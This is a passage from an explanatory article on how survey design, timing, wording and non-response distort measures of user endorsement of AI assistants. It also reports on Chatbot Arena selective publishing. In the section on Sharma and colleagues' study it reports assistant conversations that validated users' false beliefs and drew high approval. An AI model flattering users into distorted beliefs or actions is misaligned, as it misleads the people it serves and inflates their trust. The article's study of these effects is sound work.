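The developer of an assistant could likewise count thumbs-up per 1,000 conversations instead of per 100 ratings. Say version A gets 20 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down per 1,000 conversations, and version B gets 12 and 1. Version B has a slightly higher share of positive ratings, at 92 per cent against 91, but more people liked version A enough to say so. The comparison is fairest in an A/B test, because the two groups of users are, on average, equally inclined to leave ratings.

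The count of thumbs-up is no use as an estimate of endorsement, since it would put version A at 2 per cent. It is also easy to game, because asking for a thumbs-up at the end of each reply or enlarging the button would raise it without helping users more. A reply that solves a problem may even lower the count, because the user leaves immediately to get on with the job.

### Weighting the answers

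The most common correction for non-response is to give more weight to answers from groups that answered less often. Suppose subscribers make up 20 per cent of an assistant's users but 60 per cent of those who answer. If 90 per cent of the subscribers who answer and 60 per cent of the free users who answer endorse the assistant, the raw score is 78 per cent. Weighting each group by its share of all users gives 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66 per cent.

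The second figure is right only if the silent members of each group endorse the assistant at the same rate as those who answered. If very few free users answered, and only 40 per cent of those who did not answer endorse the assistant, the true figure is close to 50 per cent. In that case, weighting has removed less than half of the error, even if the subscribers who answered are fully representative of all subscribers. In the university course evaluations that Goos and Salomons studied, most of the bias also came from traits that nobody had recorded.

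The vaccine surveys support the same conclusion. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. The Household Pulse weighted by both education and race but still overstated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, to roughly imitate the Facebook survey's method, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. The difference in recruitment evidently mattered more than the difference in weighting.

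Weighting can even make the error worse. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, studied a survey of how Norway's first COVID lockdown affected people's work. In April 2020, Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults, and 47.4 per cent completed the survey. The agency also held employment and earnings records for everyone invited, so the researchers could see how nonrespondents had fared. False answers were not the problem, since 98 per cent of answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched the records.

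Weighting by the characteristics of people's municipalities barely changed the results, and weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling often increased the error. For example, among people offered the larger rewards for taking part, the survey overstated the share who lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points before weighting and 4.6 after. A weight multiplies the answers of the few people in a group who responded, and they may be its least typical members. If the only occasional users who answer a survey about an assistant are enthusiasts, weighting their answers to represent all occasional users will attribute their enthusiasm to millions of people who don't share it.

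A developer has an advantage over most pollsters because its logs include users who don't answer. It could weight the responses by how often people use the assistant and what they use it for, then check the weighted sample against a fact it knows for everyone invited and has not used in the weighting, such as whether they returned the following month. If 90 per cent of the weighted sample returned but only 60 per cent of all those invited did, the sample is still unrepresentative. A match would be less informative because, as Bradley and colleagues warn, a survey that is accurate on one question can be biased on another.

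### Paying people at random

Payment persuades more people to answer, and Dutz and colleagues show how a developer can use it to detect non-response bias without outside records. Statistics Norway randomly assigned people a chance, from zero to 10 per cent, of receiving a prepaid card worth 1,000 kroner (about 110 dollars) if they completed the survey. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have given the same answers on average if people's circumstances had nothing to do with whether they responded.

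People who took part only when offered a reward were more likely to have applied for unemployment benefits than people who took part without one. Among people offered no reward, 45.7 per cent took part, and 7.5 per cent of those participants had applied. Among people offered the larger rewards, a 7 or 10 per cent chance of the card, 51.6 per cent took part, and 10.4 per cent of those participants had applied. For every 100 people invited, that is about 3.4 applicants without a reward and 5.4 with one. The larger rewards therefore brought in about 6 more participants per 100 invited, about 2 of whom had applied. Dutz and colleagues estimate that 32 per cent of these extra participants had applied, with a wide margin of error, which is more than four times the rate among people who took part without a reward.

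A developer could test whether willingness to answer is related to opinion by offering random groups of users different amounts to answer the same question. If 80 per cent of unpaid respondents endorsed the assistant and only 70 per cent of well-paid ones did, the developer would know that the two were related. Equal scores would not rule out bias, because the test doesn't measure the opinions of users who would not answer for any amount. A small test could also miss a real difference.

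Paying users to respond could change their answers. Dutz and colleagues found no sign of this in Norway, but their questions were about facts such as jobs and working hours. People may feel more warmly towards an assistant whose maker has just paid them. Cash is a better reward than a free month of the product, which would appeal most to users who already value it. Any payment also gives people a reason to have an AI fill in the survey for them.

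In the Norwegian survey, larger rewards raised the response rate but made participants' earnings less representative of the population. Before the lockdown, participants without a reward had earned 18 per cent more than the population, and those with the larger rewards had earned 30 per cent more. A developer that paid all its users to answer and cited the higher response rate as proof of quality could likewise be publishing a less accurate figure.

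### Two kinds of silence

The people a reward persuades to answer can be a poor guide to those who still don't. In Norway, people who answered because of a reward were more likely to have had a job before the lockdown than those who answered without one. Dutz and colleagues tried two standard models that assume this trend continues, so that people who need still more persuasion are even more likely to have had a job. The models put employment before the lockdown at 77 and 83 per cent, but the records showed 57 per cent. Worst-case bounds contained the true figure but ran from 30 to 83 per cent.

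The models failed because people had different reasons for not answering. Some had seen the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time; these people tended to have jobs and good earnings. Others had probably never seen it. People who answered only after a reminder on 27 April had lower earnings and were less likely to be employed than those who had answered earlier. Paying people and reminding them therefore shifted the results in opposite directions. In work since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Dutz and colleagues built a model that allows for both reasons, and its estimates were closer to the records.

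The same distinction probably applies to assistants, where some users read the question and decide not to answer, while others close every pop-up without looking. But the new model, like the follow-up of people who left, assumes that a delay doesn't change a person's answer. Dutz and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for facts such as past earnings but less so for attitudes, which include endorsement.

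### Pursuing a random few

The random follow-up that Hansen and Hurwitz proposed works for silent users as well as for people who left. Suppose a developer asks 10,000 users, 2,000 answer, and 80 per cent of those endorse the assistant. The developer then tries to reach a random subsample of 200 of the 8,000 silent users by email, telephone and post. If 160 answer and 80 of them endorse the assistant, the figure for all 10,000 is between 48 and 64 per cent, apart from sampling error. Without the follow-up, the figure could be anywhere from 16 to 96 per cent.

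This works because the developer reached four-fifths of the subsample. If it had reached only 40 of the 200, and 32 of them had endorsed the assistant, the score would have stayed at 80 per cent and might have looked like confirmation, but the range for all 10,000 would still have been 29 to 93 per cent. J-PAL, a research centre that advises on field experiments, used to tell researchers that raising response in a subsample and giving it more weight would reduce bias. Since the Norwegian study, it has instead emphasised that a high response rate doesn't guarantee a small bias.

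Following up in several ways should help, because a telephone call may reach someone who never saw the pop-up and a payment may persuade someone who saw it and declined. A developer that invites only 2,000 users, chosen at random, can afford to telephone everyone who doesn't reply, which it could not do for 100 million. If 1,800 eventually answer, the missing 200 can move the result by at most 10 percentage points between the best case and the worst, whereas with a million ratings from 100 million users, the missing answers could move it by 99.

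## When the question is asked

A developer that got an answer from every user could still publish a misleading score, because users' opinions of an assistant change over time. A user who has just got his spreadsheet working will rate the assistant higher than he would have ten minutes earlier. A user who asked whether to quit his job may form an opinion of the advice that depends on events that haven't happened yet.

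### How a trigger chooses the answer

An in-product survey usually appears after a user action chosen by the developer, such as finishing a task or opening the app for the tenth time. Suppose 70 per cent of sessions end well, and users rate those 4.5 out of 5 on average and the rest 2.5. A survey that appears after randomly chosen sessions gives an average of 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 3.9. If it appears only after completed tasks, and 95 per cent of those sessions end well, the average is 0.95 × 4.5 + 0.05 × 2.5 = 4.4.

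If 60 of every 100 sessions include a completed task, the other 40 contain nearly all the failures:

| | Sessions | Ended well | Ended badly | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed, survey appears | 60 | 57 | 3 | 4.4 |
| No task completed, no survey | 40 | 13 | 27 | 3.15 |
| All sessions | 100 | 70 | 30 | 3.9 |

The trigger can also hide a decline. If an update makes the assistant worse, so that only 60 per cent of sessions end well, the average under random timing falls to 3.7. But if all the new failures happen in sessions without a completed task, the triggered survey still shows 4.4.

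To be considerate, a team may wait until a user completes a task before sending the survey, since a survey in the middle of a task is annoying and someone who has just finished has time to answer. It may also test several triggers and keep the one that brings the most replies or the best scores. Either way, moving the survey from random sessions to completed tasks will raise the score by half a point without any change to the assistant.

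### Endings, peaks and mood

Surveying people at the end of every session would avoid selecting which sessions to ask about, but their answers would still depend on how they remember the session. Under the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. The rule goes back to a 1993 study, described in *From Experience to Memory*, in which people moved a slider to show how pleasant or unpleasant they felt while watching short film clips, then rated each clip as a whole. Their most extreme slider reading and their final one best predicted the overall rating.

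*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* recounts another early experiment, in which participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most found less painful but still painful. When they could choose which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one.

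The rule produces that choice in a made-up example where the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first 60 seconds and then eases steadily to 6 over the extra 30. The total pain, added up second by second, is 480 for the short version and 690 for the long one, but the average of the peak and the end is 8 for the short version and 7 for the long one.

The rule also applies in hospitals. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues asked patients about their pain 20 to 30 minutes after a colonoscopy, and found that the worst pain and the final pain had an undue influence on the answers. *Evaluating the Impact of an mHealth Platform* cites this result as a sign of how quickly memory becomes biased. Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman later tested the effect of endings in a randomised trial, published in 2003. For half the patients, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end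 of the examination, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what had come before. Those patients had a longer procedure but remembered it as less unpleasant.

Endings do not always matter this much. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, researchers added two easier minutes to the end of an exercise test for 47 people. Peak breathlessness explained 43 per cent of the variation in how breathless they later remembered being, and breathlessness at the end of the test explained no additional variation.

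When people rate an assistant, giving extra weight to the ending is sometimes reasonable. A programmer who gets a working fix after an hour of failed ones has what she came for, whereas the colonoscopy patients gained nothing medically from the extra minutes. But an ending can also improve how people feel without improving the result, as a warm closing message might, and a survey at the end of the session can't distinguish that from a better result.

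Mood is another possible influence, but its effect can be hard to predict. *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (2026) analysed 400 million reviews on 33 platforms. People usually report better moods at weekends, yet the share of five-star ratings was 3 per cent lower in weekend reviews, and the share of ratings of three stars or fewer was 6 per cent higher. These differences are relative, so if 60 per cent of weekday reviews gave five stars, about 58 per cent of weekend reviews would. According to the American Marketing Association's *Customers Leave More Negative Reviews on Weekends*, the researchers ruled out changes in product quality, platform features and fake reviews. The cause may be that different people write reviews at weekends. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant should therefore survey both on the same days, because with millions of ratings even a small weekend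 effect could look like a difference between the versions.

### Experiments with review reminders

Jung, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *When to Ask Customers for Feedback [Best Practices]*, describe two randomised experiments on the timing of review reminders, with more than 300,000 customers of South Korean online marketplaces, one for travel and one for clothes. In the travel experiment, they sent reminders one, five, nine or thirteen days after the trip or other purchase. At each interval, a randomly chosen control group got no reminder, so the researchers could separate the reminder's effect from the natural decline in reviews over time.

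In *When Is the Best Time to Ask Customers for a Review?*, the same researchers report that reminders sent the next day made customers less likely to post a review, while reminders sent after 13 days made them more likely to. They think early reminders put people off by making them feel pressured, while later ones remind them of an experience they were starting to forget. Early reminders reduced reviews most among young customers, so timing can change who answers as well as how many.

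The timing of the reminder hardly affected the ratings or the length and sentiment of the reviews. This is evidence against the idea that a developer can change its score just by waiting a week. But even the earliest reminder reached travellers after the trip, when they already knew whether the hotel was clean. Someone who asks an assistant how to confront her manager can rate the advice before the meeting. The experiments did not test asking for a rating before the outcome was known, and Jung and colleagues advise giving people enough time to evaluate what they bought.

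### Approval before and after people act

Evidence on assistants comes from *Who's in Charge?*, the study by Sharma and colleagues that found above-average approval of potentially distorting conversations. The researchers estimated how common such conversations are using 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, which did not include ratings. They studied approval using a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025.

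A Claude model graded the conversations from "none" to "severe" on their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears he has a rare disease because of some common symptoms. The potential for distorted beliefs is "none" if Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms his diagnosis without caveats.

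More than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The approval analysis counted conversations graded "moderate" or "severe", so if the model graded a conversation "moderate" and a human graded it "mild", the conversation would be wrongly counted but the grade would still pass the check.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of the December conversations, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development.

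Thumbs-up made up 79.8 per cent of all ratings, and the rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential of each kind. Sharma and colleagues found that the pattern was consistent across subjects, which makes it less likely that it arose only because people rate conversations about, say, relationships more kindly than conversations about code.

Approval was low where distorted value judgements or actions had actually occurred. This does not show that people approved of the advice, acted on it and then changed their minds, because the researchers compared different conversations and did not follow the same people from one rating to the next. The researchers' definitions also produce part of the contrast. For an action to count as distorted, the user had to express regret and link it to Claude's influence, and someone who has just told Claude that its message ruined a relationship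 is unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

The order of events still matters. Sharma and colleagues analysed the part of each conversation that came before the rated message, so users who expressed regret did so before rating. They had already acted, seen what happened and returned to the same conversation. Few people do this. In the December data, the model classified 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, as containing distorted actions. The researchers think this is probably a lower bound, since people can regret an action and never come back to say so. They found no distorted value judgements in that data, so the low approval for that category in the rated data may rest on few conversations.

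Approval stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs. One summary covers about 50 conversations in which users came to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods. Some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result, and most still held the belief, which helps explain the high approval. They might report being just as satisfied in a survey three months later, especially if they had kept talking to the assistant.

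These conversations have a limited effect on an overall score. If they made up 5 per cent of rated conversations, 85 per cent of them got a thumbs-up, and every one of those users later withdrew their approval, the overall score would fall by only about 4 percentage points. The effect could be much larger for an assistant that people use mainly for personal advice.

The data also depend on what prompts people to rate. Monthly approval rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025, while a growing share of the rated conversations were potentially distorting. Sharma and colleagues suggest that, as models improve, fewer people may leave ratings because of basic failures, so other kinds of conversation would make up more of the data. More vulnerable users may also have started leaving ratings. The researchers could not distinguish these explanations from a change in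 the assistant's behaviour.

### Random moments, fixed delays and known outcomes

Asking users at random moments, rather than only after they complete a task, avoids oversampling successes. Health researchers use a similar method, ecological momentary assessment, to record symptoms as people experience them instead of relying on memory. For an assistant, this method gives a fair picture of how people feel while using it, including when tasks fail.

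The developer should first choose users at random and then choose a moment for each. If it draws from all sessions instead, frequent users will count more. Suppose 10 per cent of users account for half of all sessions, and 90 per cent of them endorse the assistant, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else. Overall, 63 per cent of users endorse the assistant, but a random sample of sessions would give 75 per cent.

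Asking users at random moments is a poor way to judge advice, because most of those moments come before the user knows how the advice turned out. Suppose 100 people ask for advice and 80 approve of it that day, but 20 of those 80 and 4 of the other 20 change their minds when they learn the outcome. If half of each group learn the outcome within a week and the rest within three months, approval will be 72 per cent after a week and 64 per cent after three months.

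A fixed delay is easy to run, and it is hard to manipulate if the developer chooses it before seeing any results. But no single delay suits every request. A programmer may know within a minute whether the code runs, while someone who changed careers may need a year. The developer could use different delays for different subjects, or ask users at the start when they expect to know the result.

Waiting to ask until the outcome is known can bring back the original trigger problem. If the software detects an outcome only when a user reports a new job, users who are still unemployed will never see the survey. Setting the date in advance avoids this, because users get the survey whether or not they have found a job.

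People can also judge advice too much by its result. A sensible application may fail because another candidate was better, and a reckless investment may pay off. *Evaluating the Impact of an mHealth Platform* notes that people unconsciously reorganise their memories to fit later events. A developer can reduce this problem by also recording the user's opinion on the day of the advice, and by asking separately how things turned out and whether the user approves of the help.

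### Forgetting and lost respondents

Waiting to survey users gives them time to forget details, and someone who has had hundreds of conversations may not remember which one influenced a decision. But the colonoscopy patients' memories were already biased within half an hour, so an early survey doesn't avoid memory bias. Overall judgements may also last better than details. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that in the 1993 film-clip study, the delay before people rated a clip made no difference to their ratings. A film clip has no later consequences, though, so this is weak evidence about advice that people go on to use. With the user's permission, a delayed survey could show the original conversation before asking about it.

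Another objection to asking later is that more people will have left or stopped answering. Suppose 100 people ask for advice, and 90 of them answer on the day, 74 approving. Depending on what the missing 10 think, approval on the day is between 74 and 84 per cent. Three months later, only 70 answer and 49 approve, so the range is 49 to 79 per cent. The later range is three times as wide, but only the later range contains the 64 per cent who approve once they know the outcome.

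The developer can also compare the same people's answers on the day and at three months. If 59 of the 70 who answered at three months had approved on the day, approval in that group fell from 84 to 70 per cent. Departures can't explain the fall, because the same 70 people gave both sets of answers. The comparison doesn't show how opinions changed among the other 30, so the developer still needs to contact people who have left.

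Asking twice could influence the second answer, since some people will try to be consistent. To check, the developer can randomly assign some users to the later survey only. If their answers match the later answers of people who took both surveys, the first survey probably had little effect.

Waiting three months to survey users slows decisions, and a team that releases a new version every month can't hold each one back that long. It can still launch based on early ratings and check later whether it chose the right version. Suppose 80 per cent of users approve of version A on the day they use it and 64 per cent approve after three months, while the figures for version B are 84 and 59 per cent. The team would launch B and discover the mistake only from the later survey.

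## How the question is worded and the answers summarised

The two versions in that example differed by five points after three months, and a change of wording can move a survey result by more than that. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a 2005 survey in which 51 per cent of respondents favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives". When the wording was about helping patients to commit suicide, 44 per cent were in favour.

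Answers can also depend on whether the question mentions a drawback. In January 2003, 68 per cent of people favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43 per cent did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A developer could ask "Are you glad you use the assistant?" or "Are you glad you use the assistant, even if you now write less on your own?" Users have to recall the drawbacks themselves when answering the first question, while the developer has chosen one for them in the second. Since reflective endorsement requires an informed user, a question that names a common benefit and a common drawback probably comes closest to measuring it.

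### Leading questions, agreement and order

"How satisfied are you?" mentions only the favourable answer, so survey researchers recommend "How satisfied or dissatisfied are you?" Friedman and Amoo (1999), in *Rating the Rating Scales*, describe a similar problem with questions that begin "How concerned are you about...?", which imply that people ought to be concerned. When researchers first asked whether people were concerned at all, significantly fewer expressed concern. "How much has the assistant helped you?" similarly implies that it has helped.

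Asking people to agree or disagree with a statement causes a different error. Respondents tend to answer "true", "agree" or "yes" whatever the question, and *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* shows that this can distort estimates of how many people hold a belief.

Suppose 10 of every 100 users agree with any statement, and 54 of the other 90 endorse the assistant. If the statement is "The assistant has been good for me", 64 people agree. If it is "The assistant has been bad for me", 46 people agree (the 36 who don't endorse it and the 10 who agree with everything), so only 54 seem to approve. A developer that gave each statement to a random half of its users would see this 10-point gap. Pew Research Center prefers to ask people to choose between two opposing statements. It also notes that less educated people are more inclined to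 agree, so an agree-or-disagree question could make an assistant seem to suit them especially well.

Earlier questions affect the answers to later ones. In December 2008, 78 per cent of Americans told Pew they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Among those who had just answered a question about George W. Bush's performance as president, the figure was 88 per cent. The direction of such effects is hard to predict. If a developer asks "Did the assistant save you time?" before "Has it been good for you overall?", some users will have the saved time in mind and answer the second question more warmly. Others will feel they have already covered the saved time and will judge the assistant on everything else.

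A survey can affect what customers do afterwards. *Mere Measurement Plus* describes an experiment at a national chain in which some customers received a survey that began by asking what had gone well. A year later, they had spent 8.25 per cent more than customers whose survey did not begin that way. If an assistant's survey had the same effect, it could raise both ratings and the return rate, and the developer might take each as confirmation of the other.

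### The answers on offer

Friedman and Amoo's example of a lopsided scale is "excellent", "very good", "good", "fair" and "poor", which has three favourable options and only one unfavourable one. How much this biases the results depends on whether users go by the position of the options or by their wording. A user with a middling opinion who goes by position will choose "good", the middle option, and the developer will count him as favourable. If he goes by wording, he will choose "fair". In the experiments that Friedman and Amoo review, wording mattered more than position.

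The numbers on a scale can also affect the answers. Researchers asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points were numbered from 0 to 10, 34 per cent chose one of the lowest six, but only 13 per cent did when the numbers ran from −5 to +5, apparently because respondents took a negative number to mean failure rather than a lack of success.

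The labels on a rating scale can also conflict with its numbers. In *Scaling The Experience Ladder*, Sellers (2010) describes a questionnaire from his car dealer that used a scale from 1 to 10, with the middle verbal label at about 3 and "excellent" at 5. A customer who received excellent service would give a 5 if they went by the labels but might give a 9 if they went by the numbers, so the average would be hard to interpret.

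People also tend to choose the options they see first. *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings* (Smyth, Israel and colleagues, 2019) is a study of eight questions in four surveys, on subjects such as a public advice service in Florida and life in Nebraska, with the order of the options varied at random. On all eight questions, more people chose "very satisfied" when it came first than when it came last. The effects were small. In earlier studies, average ratings differed between the two orders by 3.2 to 16.7 per cent of the scale's length, or roughly 0.2 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

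Putting the unfavourable answers first can also bias the results, because some people expect the best answer at the top and may tick the wrong one. Respondents in Smyth and colleagues' surveys chose "very dissatisfied" most often when the question mentioned satisfaction first but the options started with dissatisfaction, which suggests some of them made this mistake. Pew sometimes reverses the order for a random half of its respondents, which spreads the effect evenly without removing it.

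A survey without a "don't know" option will collect opinions from people who have none. Researchers have obtained opinions on the Metallic Metals Act, a law that never existed. In a later study with other invented topics, adding a "don't know" option significantly reduced meaningless answers. Many users have probably never considered whether an assistant is good for them, and if they can only answer "yes" or "no", their first reaction is counted as a measure of endorsement.

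A list of answers also steers people towards what is on it. After the 2008 presidential election, voters were asked which issue had mattered most. Of those who heard a list of five issues, 58 per cent picked the economy and 8 per cent named something that was not on the list. Of those who answered in their own words, 35 per cent named the economy and 43 per cent named something that was not on the list. A developer that asks about the assistant's effects and lists only "saves me time" and "helps me learn" will hear little about loneliness or lost skills, even if it adds a box for other answers.

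### One set of answers, several headlines

Suppose that of 100 people who answer a survey, 20 are very satisfied, 35 satisfied, 25 neutral, 12 dissatisfied and 8 very dissatisfied. The developer can truthfully report that 55 per cent are satisfied or that 80 per cent are not dissatisfied. It can also leave out the neutral answers and report that 73 per cent of people with an opinion are satisfied. The mean is 3.47 out of 5, and the share who are very satisfied minus the share who are dissatisfied or very dissatisfied is zero.

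Different summaries of the same answers can disagree about whether users are becoming more satisfied. If an update moves ten people from "satisfied" to "very satisfied" and six from "neutral" to "dissatisfied", the average score on a scale of 1 to 5 rises, the share of users who are at least satisfied stays the same, and the share who are dissatisfied grows.

| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
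| Satisfied or very satisfied | 55% | 55% |
| Not dissatisfied | 80% | 74% |
| Satisfied, among those with an opinion | 73% | 68% |
| Mean out of 5 | 3.47 | 3.51 |
| Very satisfied minus all dissatisfied | 0 | +4 |

A team that chooses its summary after seeing the answers can report an improvement, a decline or no change.

Many companies use the Net Promoter Score, which the business consultant Fred Reichheld introduced in 2003. Customers say on a scale from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend a product. Those who answer 9 or 10 are "promoters", those who answer 6 or less are "detractors", and the score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. With 40 promoters, 25 detractors and 35 people in between, the score is 15.

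The cut-offs make some improvements count for a lot and others for nothing. If ten of those 100 customers go from 8 to 9, the score rises from 15 to 25. If ten go from 0 to 6, it doesn't change, although their opinion of the product has improved much more. Employees whose pay depends on the score therefore gain most by focusing on customers who are almost happy enough to give a 9. They can also avoid surveying anyone who has complained. Reichheld himself has criticised companies for tying bonuses to the score, because employees then plead with customers for a 10.

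Even an accurate recommendation score would be a doubtful measure of endorsement. A user might recommend an assistant to a colleague who needs help with spreadsheets and still regret how much he himself confides in it.

### Better than what?

A user who says an assistant has been good for her must be comparing it with something, perhaps a search engine, a friend's advice or no help at all. Unless the question names the alternative, users will choose different ones and so will be answering different questions.

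Naming the alternative in the question introduces another wording effect. In one experiment that Friedman and Amoo describe, German students compared their male and female high school teachers. When asked whether the female teachers had been more or less empathetic than the male ones, 41 per cent said the women had been more empathetic. When asked about the male teachers compared with the female ones, only 9 per cent rated the women as more empathetic. People seem to think mostly about the side they are asked about. "Is the assistant more helpful than a search engine?" may therefore bring the assistant's special strengths to mind, while the reverse question favours the search engine.

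The answer can also depend on what other people do. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied TikTok and Instagram in experiments that gave college students a financial reason to answer truthfully. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use of a product as given, the platforms made students better off. But a student who stays off a platform that everyone else uses may suffer for it, for instance by being left out. When the researchers included this harm, they found that the platforms made students worse off. They call this a product market trap, in which active users would prefer that the product did not exist.

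Suppose a student's wellbeing is 0 if nobody uses the platform, −3 if everyone including her uses it, and −10 if everyone except her uses it. Because −3 is better than −10, she will keep her account and truthfully tell the company that she would hate to lose it, but she would also vote to abolish the platform.

The experiments did not cover AI assistants, whose usefulness depends less on whether one's friends use them. Still, some job applicants might feel they need an assistant only because everyone else's letters are now polished. If asked "Would you miss it?", they would all say yes and be counted as satisfied. A developer could also ask users whether they would be better off if nobody had such a tool, and publish the answers to both questions.

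### Trying many versions and publishing one

A team with three wordings, two question orders, four summaries and five groups of users has 120 figures to choose from, and some will look good by chance. If the team checks 20 separate groups for a rise in approval after an update that changed nothing, using the usual two-sided 5 per cent significance test, it has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one significant rise. Repeating the survey with a fresh sample would usually show that the rise was due to chance, but it would not reveal the effect of a leading question, which would bias the new answers too.

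The same kind of selection affects Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. A model that leads another by 100 points would win about 64 per cent of the votes between them, excluding ties. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased versions privately and could publish only the best version's score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

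Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models are in the ranking. To measure how much a company could gain, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many versions, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

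The ranking's operator, now called Arena, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores differed by no more than ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores still tends to overstate its model's performance. Arena also objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores varied. It estimated the actual inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

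Luck alone could plausibly produce a figure of that size. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's score has a typical error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. A model with an 11-point lead would win just under 52 per cent of votes.

Arena added that testing several versions helps companies find their best model. This is true if the version that wins votes is also the most useful. But *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Maverick model reached second place in a version "optimized for conversationality", while the public had access to a slightly different one. New votes would not correct that kind of advantage.

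The September 2025 version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* lets every company test several unreleased versions of a model. If a model collected its votes before release, its score is marked as preliminary until enough new ones arrive. The new votes help correct scores that were high by luck, but companies still receive the results of unreleased versions privately. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. In a related complaint about LMArena's first response, the software developer Simon Willison argued that the hidden scores would help people judge how well companies build useful models. When a company surveys its own users, outsiders may not even know how many surveys it ran.

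### Fixing the question before seeing the answers

A developer can rule out much of this by registering its survey in advance, that is, publishing a dated plan before it collects any answers. The plan should contain the exact questions and answer options, their order, whom the developer will ask and when, the summary it will report, and any groups it will report separately. The plan has to cover every survey the developer runs for publication, because otherwise the developer could register ten surveys and publish only one.

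Registering a bad question doesn't improve it, so the developer should test its drafts first. Pew often gives two versions of a question to random halves of its sample, so any difference larger than chance would explain must come from the wording. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points. The developer of a popular assistant could easily survey enough users to detect a 1-point difference.

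Such a test shows that wording affects the answers, but not which wording is right. If "How satisfied are you?" gives 80 per cent and "How satisfied or dissatisfied are you?" gives 74, the developer has good reason to prefer the balanced version. If two questions are equally balanced, the developer may have no reason to prefer either and should publish both results.

Pew's reports include the exact wording and order of the questions, along with the results of earlier surveys that asked them. A developer could do the same and publish how many people chose each answer. Readers could then calculate the summary they prefer. In the example of the update, they would see that six more people had become dissatisfied.

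A biased question can mislead even a developer that cares only about changes and never alters the wording. Keeping the wording identical does help, and Pew does so when it tracks opinion over time. But a question that already gets 95 per cent favourable answers leaves little room to show an improvement. It can also miss a decline, because a user whose opinion of the assistant drops from excellent to good still counts as favourable.

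## When the assistant conducts the survey itself

Even a well-worded question can get different answers depending on who asks it, which survey researchers call an interviewer effect. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether computers can cause this effect too. Thirty people did a task on a text-based computer and then rated the computer's performance. Some answered on the same computer, some on another identical one, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings, and their ratings varied less. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 30 other people and computers that spoke.

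Reeves and Nass (1996) point out that if they phoned a reader to ask about their book, the reader would probably say it was fine, but might be less kind to another caller. An assistant that asks its users whether it has been good for them has the same problem. If its users are polite, the score will be too high, and because polite answers vary less, the margin of error will be too small.

### Is the effect real?

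Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people. The CASA ("computers are social actors") theory says that people unconsciously treat computers as they treat one another. Following the original script, the computer presented 20 facts about American culture, set a 12-question test, told everyone they had got eight answers right and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. In the original experiment, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, while in Heyselaar's it was 5.7 on both.

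The original comparison had only ten people in each group, so a difference had to be almost as large as a standard deviation to be statistically significant. A study that small will exaggerate any modest effect it detects. Heyselaar's result makes an effect of nearly one standard deviation unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one of about 0.3, which could still matter to a developer. If 70 per cent of users approved of an assistant and politeness raised everyone's answers by that much, about 80 per cent would say they approved (assuming opinions are normally distributed).

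Heyselaar also notes that people may now be polite on both computers because they assume that all computers are connected. Both averages fit this explanation because they are close to the original score for the same computer. But the similarity may be a coincidence, since the original participants were Stanford students in the early 1990s and Heyselaar's were recruited at a Dutch university.

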